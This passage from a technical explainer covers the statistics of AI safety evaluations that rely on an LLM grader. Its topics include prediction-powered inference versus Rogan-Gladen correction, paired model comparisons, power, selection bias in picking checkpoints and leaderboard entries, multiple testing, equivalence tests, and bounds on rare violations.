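estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled responses − flagged rate on labelled responses)

Any λ chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the difference in brackets is zero on average. The choice affects only the variance. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the best value for yes-or-no labels works out as

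λ = (share of all responses without human labels) × (violation rate among flagged responses − violation rate among passed ones)

In the labelled sample, 21 of the 28 flagged responses were violations (75%), as were 4 of the 172 that the grader passed (2.3%). Each extra flag therefore predicts about 0.73 extra violations. The 400 responses without human labels make up two-thirds of the 600, so λ is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.5, and PPI++ lowers the violation rate estimated from the human labels by one percentage point, to 11.5%.

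Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator has the same form when it uses the same labelled sample, with λ equal to 1/J. Here the sample gives a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 96%, so J is 0.80 and λ is 1.25. All the estimates in this table come from the same labels. The standard errors assume a true rate of 11%, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
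|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 12.5% | 2.2 |
| PPI++ | about 0.5 | 11.5% | 1.7 |
| PPI | 1 | 10.5% | 2.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/J | 10.0% | 2.6 |

Plain PPI is no more precise than the 200 human labels alone, even though it also uses 400 verdicts from a fairly good grader. Its variance is

variance = *f*(1 − *f*) / *n* + (variance of verdict minus human label) / *m*

where *m* is the number of human-labelled responses. The two parts correspond to standard errors of 1.6 and 1.5 points, which combine to 2.2.

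Much of the waste arises because plain PPI averages the grader's verdicts only over the 400 unlabelled responses, as van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) point out in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*. If the grader were perfect, for example, plain PPI would ignore the 200 human-labelled responses and report the rate on the other 400. An older estimator from research on missing data averages the verdicts over all 600, which is equivalent to setting λ to 0.67. This lowers the standard error to about 1.8 points, and tuning λ lowers it to 1.7.

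Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking in this example holds more generally. In large samples with randomly chosen labels, PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as PPI, and PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. Rogan-Gladen's disadvantage grows quickly as graders get worse. In simulations where the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

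### How much labelling a grader can save

The variance of PPI++ with the best λ is

variance = [ *x*(1 − *x*) / *m* ] × [ 1 − (*n* / (*n* + *m*)) × ρ² ]

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. The first bracket is the variance from human labels alone, and the second is the saving. In the example ρ² is 0.62, so the 400 graded responses make the 200 human labels as informative as 342.

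Grading more responses increases *n*, but the second bracket can never fall below 1 − ρ². *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the result in this form. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator can do better without further assumptions. The limit exists because the evaluators have to learn the grader's error rates from the human labels, and it would disappear if they knew those rates exactly.

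The saving depends on the violation rate as well as on the grader:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True violation rate | ρ² | Human labels that 200 are worth with unlimited grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 97% | 50% | 0.68 | 630 |
| 85% and 97% | 11% | 0.62 | 530 |
| 85% and 97% | 2% | 0.30 | 285 |
| 70% and 80% | 11% | 0.13 | 230 |

A grader that more than doubles the effective number of human labels on a fairly unsafe model increases it by less than half on a safe one. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Arawjo suggests using a grader only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. With unlimited grading, 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as 333 would alone if ρ² is 0.4, or 250 if it is 0.2.

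The Rogan-Gladen correction improves on human labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues compare the two methods, assuming unlimited automated grading and the same number of human labels for each. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85% for the correction to do better at a violation rate of 50%. By the same formula, they must exceed 92% at a rate of 11% and 99% at a rate of 1%. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

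Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes, on three pairs of models with between 414 and 494 votes each. They kept a random tenth of the votes as human labels and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 grade the answers. PPI++ produced 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen and about 24 to 26 from the usual formula applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The graders' J, between 0.14 and 0.46, was too low to reduce the number of human labels needed. The correction was an improvement only over using the raw verdicts, which gave intervals that in some cases never contained the true win rate.

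### When one calibration set serves both models

If the grader's error rates are the same for every model, evaluators can measure them once and then use Rogan-Gladen to correct each new model's score without any more human labels, whereas PPI++ needs new labels for each model. Fiedler tested how badly reusing the error rates can distort a comparison between models.

He used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could stand in for human labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and a grader read their reasoning, without the final letter, and judged whether it led to the right answer. A random third of the questions served for calibration. For shared calibration, Fiedler measured the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models, as a company might when a new model challenges one that it has already studied.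 These are the biology results with Mistral Large as the grader:

| Method | Calibration answers from | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key (true difference) | – | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | – | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | Qwen | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | Both models | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate | Both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

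Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts placed it well below Qwen, and correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen made the gap much wider. The grader, Mistral Large, had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the shared correction treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong.

The shared correction could never have put Gemma ahead. When both models have the same sensitivity and specificity, the specificity cancels out of the comparison, and

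corrected difference = raw difference / J

The J for Qwen was 0.38, so the corrected difference is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. Dividing by a positive number below 1 makes the difference larger but can't change its sign. If the wrong model scores better on the raw verdicts, shared calibration will widen its lead.

Separate calibration for each model removed this bias, but J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had the right sign but was ten points too large, and its interval just missed the true difference. Fiedler takes this as a warning about every method when the grader is this poor. But a poor grader doesn't bias PPI++, which then relies more on the labelled questions, so an unlucky random split is probably a better explanation. Fiedler computed his intervals by resampling the questions within that one split.

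Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. In biology that difference was −0.29 (the interval excluded zero), so evaluators would have had warning. In mathematics the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero, but shared calibration still failed. It estimated that Gemma was 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0), when the true difference was +0.3.

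A comparison based on raw verdicts can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts gave the two models accuracies of 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The two errors were almost equal, so the difference between the models was nearly correct.

### What this does to the fall from 12% to 8%

The corrected fall of 4.9 points rests on the assumption that the grader has the same error rates on both models. Its specificity might instead be 0.94 for the old model and 0.97 for the new one, perhaps because the old model's refusals repeat more of the harmful request. If the sensitivity is still 0.85 for both, the old model's corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.06) / 0.79 = 7.6%, the new model's is still 6.1%, and the fall is 1.5 points. If the specificities were swapped, the fall would be 8.4 points.

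A 200-response calibration set is too small to show which of these is true. If a grader passes 194 of 200 acceptable responses, the Wilson interval for its specificity runs from 93.6% to 98.6%, which includes both 94% and 97%. Even with 200 labelled acceptable responses from each model, an estimated difference of 3 percentage points in specificity would have a standard error of 2.1 points. The evaluators would need about 750 from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

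Fiedler derives a general formula for this bias. For violation rates, applying the new model's calibration to the old model shifts the old model's corrected rate by

[ *x* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *x*) × (difference in specificity) ] / J

where *x* is the old model's true rate, each difference is the old model's value minus the new one's, and J belongs to the new model. With a true rate of 7.6% and a specificity difference of −0.03, the shift is 3.4 points, which accounts for the whole change from 4.9 to 1.5.

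The formula also shows why equal values of J are not enough. If the grader had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.94 on the old model, J would be 0.82 for both models, so Fiedler's check would find no difference. But the old model's true rate would be 7.3%, not 11.0%. When violations are rare, evaluators should compare the specificities directly.

They can only do that with human labels for both models, which requires much of the labelling that shared calibration was supposed to avoid. Once they have a random labelled sample from each model, they can use PPI++, which doesn't require the error rates to be equal. Fiedler considers sharing reasonable after evaluators have established that a grader is stable across a particular set of models. They would need to check its stability again for a new model trained to phrase its refusals differently.

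### Which assumption is safer

PPI and PPI++ are valid however the grader behaves, but only if the labelled responses are a random sample from the test. Suppose the evaluators calibrate on an old collection in which 30% of responses are violations, and the grader has its usual sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.97. It flags 27.6% of that collection, 2.4 points too few. PPI would add those 2.4 points to the 12% flagged for the old model and report 14.4%. Rogan-Gladen would use the sensitivity and specificity and correctly report 11.0%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where only the share of correct answers differed between the calibration set and the test.

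Lee and colleagues consider stable error rates realistic because evaluators use the same grader and instructions for both sets, but this is too optimistic for many safety tests. Even with the same instructions, a grader can make more mistakes on long responses, on some subjects or on one model's style, as Fiedler's results show. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest labeling examples from separate groups, such as short and long responses, so that evaluators can measure each group's error rates, correct its score and then combine the results.

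| Method | Which responses people label | What must hold | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | A random sample from the test | Nothing about the grader | Too few labels |
| Rogan-Gladen | Violations and acceptable responses from any source | The same sensitivity and specificity as in the test | Error rates that differ between models or subjects, or a small J |
| PPI and PPI++ | A random sample from the test | Nothing about the grader | Labels from another model or a selected sample |

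The Rogan-Gladen correction can also give impossible rates. If the grader flagged only 2% of a very safe model's responses, a specificity of 0.97 would give a corrected rate of −1.2%. Lee and colleagues set negative rates to zero. A negative rate may be due to chance, but it may also mean that the specificity measured on the calibration set doesn't apply to this model.

For most tests of a single model, PPI++ with a random sample is safer than Rogan-Gladen, because evaluators can make sure that the sample is random but can't make sure that the grader treats every model alike. Rogan-Gladen makes more sense when nobody can label responses from the model under test, such as when an outside group has only the published flagged rate and an older validation study. The group should show how the result changes if the specificity is a few percentage points higher or lower.

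### Small calibration sets

The PPI++ formulas need enough labels to estimate λ. At a violation rate of 11%, a random sample of 15 responses has a 17% chance of containing no violations. The violation rate in the human labels and the estimated λ are then both zero, so the corrected score is zero too.

Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, produces no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. With 15 or more, it repeatedly resamples the labels to see how unstable λ is and moves the estimate towards a steadier value. It also includes the uncertainty in λ in the interval. The package has corrected versions of nine common statistical tests, which Arawjo built because researchers often report high agreement between the grader and people and then run ordinary tests on the raw scores. His simulations found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding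 was highest when agreement was almost perfect. A plausible reason is that a very consistent grader adds little noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

Shen and colleagues accept a little bias to reduce noise. They use maximum likelihood, a standard technique, to find the combination of violation rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes the human and grader labels most probable. They also restrict sensitivity and specificity to ranges calculated from the human labels, by default 75% Bayesian intervals, so that a few odd labels can't push them to implausible values. They tested the method on SafeRLHF, a collection of responses with human safety labels, by estimating how often a small model called Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The restriction reduced the estimate's mean squared error by about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve.

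A second version sorts responses by the grader's confidence and estimates its error rates separately in each group. With few labels, this reduced the mean squared error by more than 30%. But if the ranges exclude the true values, collecting more data does not remove the bias, and a wrong range for the specificity does the most damage when violations are rare. The paper's theory covers fixed values for the error rates, not ranges estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for the method as used in practice comes from experiments.

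PPI++ leaves more room for improvement when the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no. On a scale from 1 to 5, responses with a 5 might be violations 90% of the time, those with a 4 only 20%, and those with a 3 or less almost never. PPI++ can only multiply the scores by a constant, which can't fit that pattern. Van der Laan and van der Laan propose using the human labels to replace each score with an estimated violation rate, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower rate. They prove that in large samples no other conversion that keeps the order of the scores gives a smaller variance, and they provide a package called ppi_aipw. For yes-or-no verdicts, their method doesn't improve on PPI++ in large samples, because PPI++ already reaches that minimum variance.

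## Comparing two models or two versions

Arawjo points out that comparing error bars by eye doesn't show whether a difference could easily be chance. The 95% intervals for the old model's 12% (8.8% to 15.2%) and the new model's 8% (5.3% to 10.7%) overlap. They would stop overlapping only if the rates were more than 5.8 points apart, the sum of their half-widths. Adding the half-widths assumes that both estimates are far off at once and in opposite directions, which rarely happens with independent errors.

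The right calculation uses the standard error of the difference. If each model had answered its own random sample of 400 requests, it would be

SE = √(1.62² + 1.36²) = 2.1 points

and the 95% interval for the fall of 4 points would run from about −0.1 to 8.1. It only just includes zero, although the separate intervals overlap by almost two points. With a fall of 5 points, the separate intervals would still overlap, but the interval for the difference would exclude zero.

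### Pairing by prompt

Both models answered the same 400 requests, so the evaluators can compare them request by request:

| | New model flagged | New model passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model flagged | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Old model passed | 14 | 338 | 352 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

Subtracting the new model's label from the old one's gives +1 for 30 requests, −1 for 14 and 0 for the other 356. The average is 16/400, the same 4 points as before. The variance of these differences is 44/400 − 0.04² = 0.108, so the standard error is √(0.108/400), or 1.65 points. The interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points and now excludes zero.

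Pairing helps because some requests draw violations from most models and others from hardly any. If the test includes many of the first kind, both models' scores go up, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared error. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the models' scores, divided by the number of items. Here the two models' labels have a correlation of 0.40, and pairing removes about 40% of the variance. Without pairing, the evaluators would need about 660 requests per model for the same precision.

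Readers can't do this calculation from the published percentages. Totals of 48 and 32 flags could involve anywhere from 16 to 80 discordant requests (those on which the models got different labels), giving a standard error between 1.0 and 2.2 points. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant requests. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, each of the 44 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

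(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 5.8

which is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, because counts change in whole steps. That gives 5.1, also above the threshold.

When there are few discordant requests, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Forty-four tosses split 30 to 14 or more unevenly, in either direction, 2.3% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models don't differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) tests only whether a model has become worse, so it counts one direction, which would halve the p-value to 1.1%. An evaluator who picks the direction after seeing the results doubles the risk of a false alarm. For tests with 15 to 100 items, Arawjo's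 simulations support a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact observed split and gives 1.6% here.

Both the paired and the unpaired analysis compare how often the grader flags each model's responses, which can differ from how often the responses are violations. If the grader's errors differ between the models, they could account for the entire fall in the flagged rate. If the requests share templates, the standard error of the difference needs the same clustering adjustment as that of a single score.

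### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose the true fall is 4 points and the models disagree on 11% of requests, as in the example. To be significant, the observed fall has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Eighty percent of estimates lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. So for 80% power the true fall has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error with *n* prompts is √(0.108 / *n*), which gives

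*n* = 2.80² × 0.108 / 0.04² ≈ 530

If the evaluators used different prompts for each model, they would need about 880 per model. The 400 prompts in the example gave them a 68% chance of detecting a 4-point fall, so there was a 32% chance they would have missed it.

The required number of prompts grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 2-point fall with the same discordance takes about 2,150 prompts. With only 100 prompts, the test has 80% power to detect a fall of about 9 points, from the old model's 12% to 3%. It would detect a 4-point fall less than a quarter of the time. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation for a 3-point difference. The variance he uses, 0.111, is hypothetical but close to the one here.

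Repeated runs can replace some of the prompts. If the new model's responses vary between runs as much as the old model's, five runs of each model would reduce the number of prompts needed from 530 to about 220, but would roughly double the number of responses per model.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs their coding agents would need to detect an improvement with 80% power. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply only to improvements on the same 500 tasks.

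### Why significant improvements look too large

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 400 prompts and 11% discordance, a fall is significant only if it is at least 3.2 points, so a smaller true improvement can reach significance only when chance exaggerates it:

| True fall (points) | Prompts | Chance of a significant fall | Average size of the significant falls (points) |
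|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 68% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 400 | 23% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 23% | 8.4 |

If developers announce only significant improvements, readers will see the figures in the last column and not those in the first. If many developers with true improvements of 1 or 2 points each test on 400 prompts, the few who reach significance by chance would be expected to report falls of about 4 points. The paired interval of 0.8 to 7.2 includes those smaller values, so its lower half deserves at least as much attention as the headline figure. The developer could repeat the comparison on a larger set of new prompts and publish the result whatever it is.

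### Picking the best checkpoint

A developer often has several candidates for the new model, such as checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), and releases the one with the best score. If five checkpoints are equally safe and the errors in their scores are independent and approximately normal, the chosen one will look on average 1.16 standard errors safer than it is. For a flagged rate of 12% on 400 prompts, that is 1.9 percentage points. The average overstatement is 1.5 standard errors with ten candidates and 1.9 with twenty.

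In practice all five checkpoints would answer the same prompts, so their errors would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.40, the advantage shrinks to about 1.5 points, which is still more than a third of the 4-point fall. The winner's own confidence interval does not reflect this advantage. If the checkpoints really differ in safety, the developer will also tend to pick a safer one, but the winner's score will still be too good on average.

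Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for whole leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, they made 5,000 random draws of 268 tasks from the full 500, with replacement, and ranked all 173 entries on each draw. They compared each winner's score on the draw with its score on all 500 tasks. The average excess, scaled to the size of the full test, was 0.9 points. Subtracting it would lower the two entries tied for first from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

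The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Comparing the rises with 0.9 points is a little unfair to the new leaders, because selection had also inflated each previous leader's score and some of the inflation cancels. But the median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks. Even if the new leader had solved every task the old one solved plus four more, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.125.

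To check their correction, Xu and colleagues chose the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The average error in the leader's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations of randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that some resampling methods overcorrected when the options were nearly tied, making the winner look worse than it was. It also found that a clear winner usually needed no correction.

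A held-out final test avoids the problem more simply. The developer uses one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint, then tests only that checkpoint, once, on prompts that played no part in the choice. The old model has to answer the final prompts too. If the developer dislikes the result and tries another checkpoint, the final set has become part of the selection, and the developer needs a new final set.

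### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Selection can affect comparisons between companies' models, as on the voting website Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of the site's votes from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could see how its variants scored and publish only the one it preferred. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

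"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of how much scores on Chatbot Arena vary by chance, using two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also uses a simulation to estimate that a company testing 20 variants would raise its best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

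Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed much of this. It replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with a spread the researchers had chosen, so the simulated gain mixes real differences between variants with luck. Only the gain from luck is bias, because a leaderboard is meant to identify the better variant. In Arena's simulation with identical models, testing 50 variants raised the score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain faded as new users voted. Arena promised that if more than ten variants had been in testing at once, it would label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

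Arena also dismissed the gap between the identical copies because their confidence intervals overlapped. The conclusion is right, but the overlap doesn't justify it. The gap was well within chance because it was 17 points with a standard error of about 15. This supports Singh and colleagues' point, since chance was enough to move a model past four rivals. A company that always published the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

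In an earlier reply, Arena said that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, which is that companies can choose which model to release after seeing the scores, while the public never sees the other scores.

Arena correctly distinguishes real differences from luck and argues that fresh votes remove the luck, but most safety tests don't collect fresh votes. If a developer tries 27 checkpoints on the same 400 prompts, the best checkpoint's published score will partly reflect luck until someone tests it on new prompts.

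### Twelve categories and many possible analyses

Evaluators often compare two models separately on each type of harm. AILuminate, for example, has twelve hazard categories. If the models are equally safe and each category gets an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with twelve categories each p-value has to be at most 0.42%. The example's p-value of about 2% is significant if the evaluators planned a single comparison, but not if it is the smallest of twelve. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% / 12, the next smallest with 5% / 11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

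Both methods can be too conservative when the results are strongly correlated, as they usually are when many models answer the same prompts. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five system prompts each make 780 pairs. With at least 30 items, he recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for the correlation by using resampling to estimate how large the most extreme result would be if there were no true differences.

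Corrections for multiple comparisons can't make up for small categories. If the 400 requests covered twelve subjects equally, each subject would have about 33 requests, and the models would disagree on three or four of them. An exact McNemar test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level, and at least nine after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests. The evaluators would do better to name one main comparison in advance and report the category results only as descriptive, with their intervals.

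Multiple testing can also happen when only one test is published. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) recounts the "garden of forking paths" argument, that an analyst who chooses a test after looking at the data can get an invalid p-value even if they run only that test. In a safety evaluation, analysts must decide how to handle unreadable responses, how to weight the categories and what confidence threshold the grader should use for flagging a response. They may be tempted to reconsider these choices if the first results look odd. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its response, and the model's measured accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6% for the same responses.

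Evaluators can prevent this by writing down their whole analysis plan before they see the scores. A dated, published plan is more convincing than one kept inside the company. Evaluators can still look for unexpected patterns afterwards, as long as they label them as exploratory and test them on new data.

A plan removes the temptation, but it leaves open whether another reasonable plan would have given a different answer. A specification curve addresses that by running every defensible analysis, sorting the results by size and marking which choices led to each. For the example, with two ways of weighting the subjects and two ways of treating the grader's errors, it has four points:

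| Weighting of fraud and weapons | Correction for grader errors | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 2.0 |
| Equal | Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.97 | 2.4 |
| By number of requests | None | 4.0 |
| By number of requests | Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.97 | 4.9 |

These figures use the split in which fraud flags fell from 42 to 24 and weapons flags rose from 6 to 8. The weighting matters far more than the correction, so the developer needs to justify the weighting.

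Real specification curves can be much longer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to produce 4,392 analyses of one survey question about immigration and support for welfare. The agents were told to play researchers with opposing beliefs, and those beliefs affected which analyses they chose. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), only a small number of the reasonable analyses gave a result similar to the original study's, and the results depended strongly on how the analyst modelled time. A weighting that doesn't fit the estimand is still wrong, even if most of the other analyses on the curve agree with it.

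### Showing that a model is no worse, or equivalent

Sometimes a developer wants to show that a change did no harm. Suppose the developer compresses a model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it costs less to run. On the same 400 requests, the grader flags 48 of the original's responses and 50 of the compressed version's. For 20 requests it flags only the original's response, and for 22 it flags only the compressed version's. McNemar's test finds no significant difference, and the developer announces that compression doesn't affect safety.

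The flagged rate rose by 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.6, so the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 3.7. The difference is not significant, but the data don't rule out a real increase, and even a rise of more than 3 points is compatible with them. A non-significant difference may only mean that the test was too small. A test with ten prompts, for example, would almost never produce a significant difference.

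To show that the compressed version is no worse, the developer has to choose a margin, the largest rise it would accept, say 2 points. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a rise that large. At the 5% level, they do if the upper end of the 90% interval is below 2. (A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, and only the upper side matters here.) An equivalence test also has to rule out a fall of 2 points or more, so the whole 90% interval has to lie between −2 and 2. Statisticians call this procedure TOST, for two one-sided tests.

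| Compared with the original model | Change in flagged rate (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5% | No worse, with a margin of 2 | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 400 prompts | −4.0 | −6.7 to −1.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compressed version, 400 prompts | +0.5 | −2.2 to 3.2 | No | No | No |
| Compressed version, 4,000 prompts | +0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
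| Compressed version, 40,000 prompts | +0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the rise is real but smaller than the margin. Gringras found the same for one of his scaffolds, and *NOLLI* (2026), which tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, found it for four models. Those models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but were equivalent within the study's margin of 10. A margin that wide would be useless for the compressed model, since it would let the flagged rate rise from 12% to almost 22%. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much extra harm is acceptable.

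For planning, Amogh Singh gives the formula

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × discordance / margin²

which assumes that the true difference is zero. With 10.5% discordance and a margin of 2 points, it gives about 1,620 prompts. Singh describes this as 80% power for equivalence, but it is 80% for each of the two one-sided tests, and both pass together only 60% of the time. For 80% power overall, 1.282 has to replace 0.842, which raises the number to about 2,250. The original formula is right for a non-inferiority test. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of prompts in either case.

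Developers rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims, from research papers, model cards and software documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance or published results for individual items on the tasks behind the claim. The claims were about general ability, not safety, and Singh doesn't call any of them false.

Two models with similar totals can also differ on many individual items. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. In the example, compression led to flags on 22 requests that the original had handled acceptably and removed flags on 20 others. If many of the 22 concern weapons and the 20 concern minor fraud, the compressed version is more dangerous despite an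 almost identical score.

A poor grader makes equivalence easier to show, because it multiplies the true difference between the models by Youden's J, which shrinks it. If J is 0.82 for both versions, an evaluator who wants to rule out a 2-point rise in the violation rate must use a margin of 1.6 points for the flagged rate.

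## Testing for rare failures and safety thresholds

A developer may need to show that a model almost never gives the most dangerous kinds of help, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, not just that it is no worse than the previous model. Such tests often find no failures, in which case the usual confidence interval has zero width.

### What zero violations in 400 shows

Suppose people read all 400 of a model's responses and find no violations. If the true rate is *x* and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *x*)⁴⁰⁰. That is 13% at a rate of 0.5% and 1.8% at a rate of 1%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

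upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 400 responses this is 0.75%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives almost the same answer, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of prompts a test needs:

| Upper limit to show | Prompts needed with no violations | Prompts needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

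Evaluators have to choose between the last two columns in advance. If they plan 299 prompts, find one violation and then continue to 473, they give the model two chances to pass. A model with a true rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The formula is also valid only if the prompts are independent. If the 400 requests come from 40 templates and carry only as much information as 143 independent ones, the limit rises to 2.1%. A test without violations can't be used to estimate how strongly results for variants of the same template are correlated, so the estimate has to come from other models or earlier tests.

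### Misses and false flags

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 misses 15% of violations. If it scores the 400 responses and human reviewers confirm none of its flags, the 0.75% limit applies only to violations the grader would catch. The limit for all violations is 0.75% / 0.85, or about 0.88%.

That assumes the evaluators know the sensitivity exactly. If they measured it on 100 labelled violations, the true value could be as low as 0.77. They can allow for both uncertainties by calculating each limit with a 2.5% risk of error. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are related. The limit on the violation rate becomes 0.92% / 0.77, or about 1.2%. Even this limit can't be relied on if the rare violations are of a kind that the labelled ones didn't include and the grader is worse at spotting them.

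False flags cause more trouble. With a specificity of 0.97, the grader would flag about 12 of 400 responses from a model that never broke the rule. The chance of no flags would be about 1 in 200,000. If this grader reports zero flags, the evaluators should check whether the responses were empty or the grader failed to run before accepting the result.

Suppose a grader flags 85% of violations and 3% of acceptable responses. When violations are rare, most of its flags are false. If 1% of responses are violations, 10,000 responses contain 100 violations, and the grader flags 85 of them. It also flags 297 of the 9,900 acceptable responses, so only 85 of its 382 flags, about 22%, are correct. If 0.1% of responses are violations, less than 3% of its flags are correct.

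Repeated attempts make this worse. If the evaluators try one prompt 50 times and the grader wrongly flags each acceptable response with an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%

In a test that counts a request as a failure after a single flag, a model that never broke the rule would fail on about 313 of 400 requests.

A grader's errors on the 50 responses to one prompt are rarely independent, because those responses tend to resemble each other. Suppose the grader never errs on 90% of prompts and wrongly flags 30% of responses to the other 10%. Its average false-flag rate is still 3%, but only about 10% of prompts would get a false flag in 50 attempts. If it instead flagged every response to 3% of prompts and never erred on the rest, only 3% of prompts would get a false flag. To keep a prompt's chance of a false flag to no more than 5% however the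 errors depend on each other, the grader's false-flag rate would have to be at most 0.1% per attempt.

### Reading the flags and a sample of the rest

Human reviewers should therefore read every flagged response in a test for rare failures. This removes the false flags and is usually practical, since in the example it means reading 382 responses instead of 10,000. But it can't show how many violations the grader missed. Reviewers would confirm the same 85 violations whether the other 9,618 responses contained 15 violations or 500.

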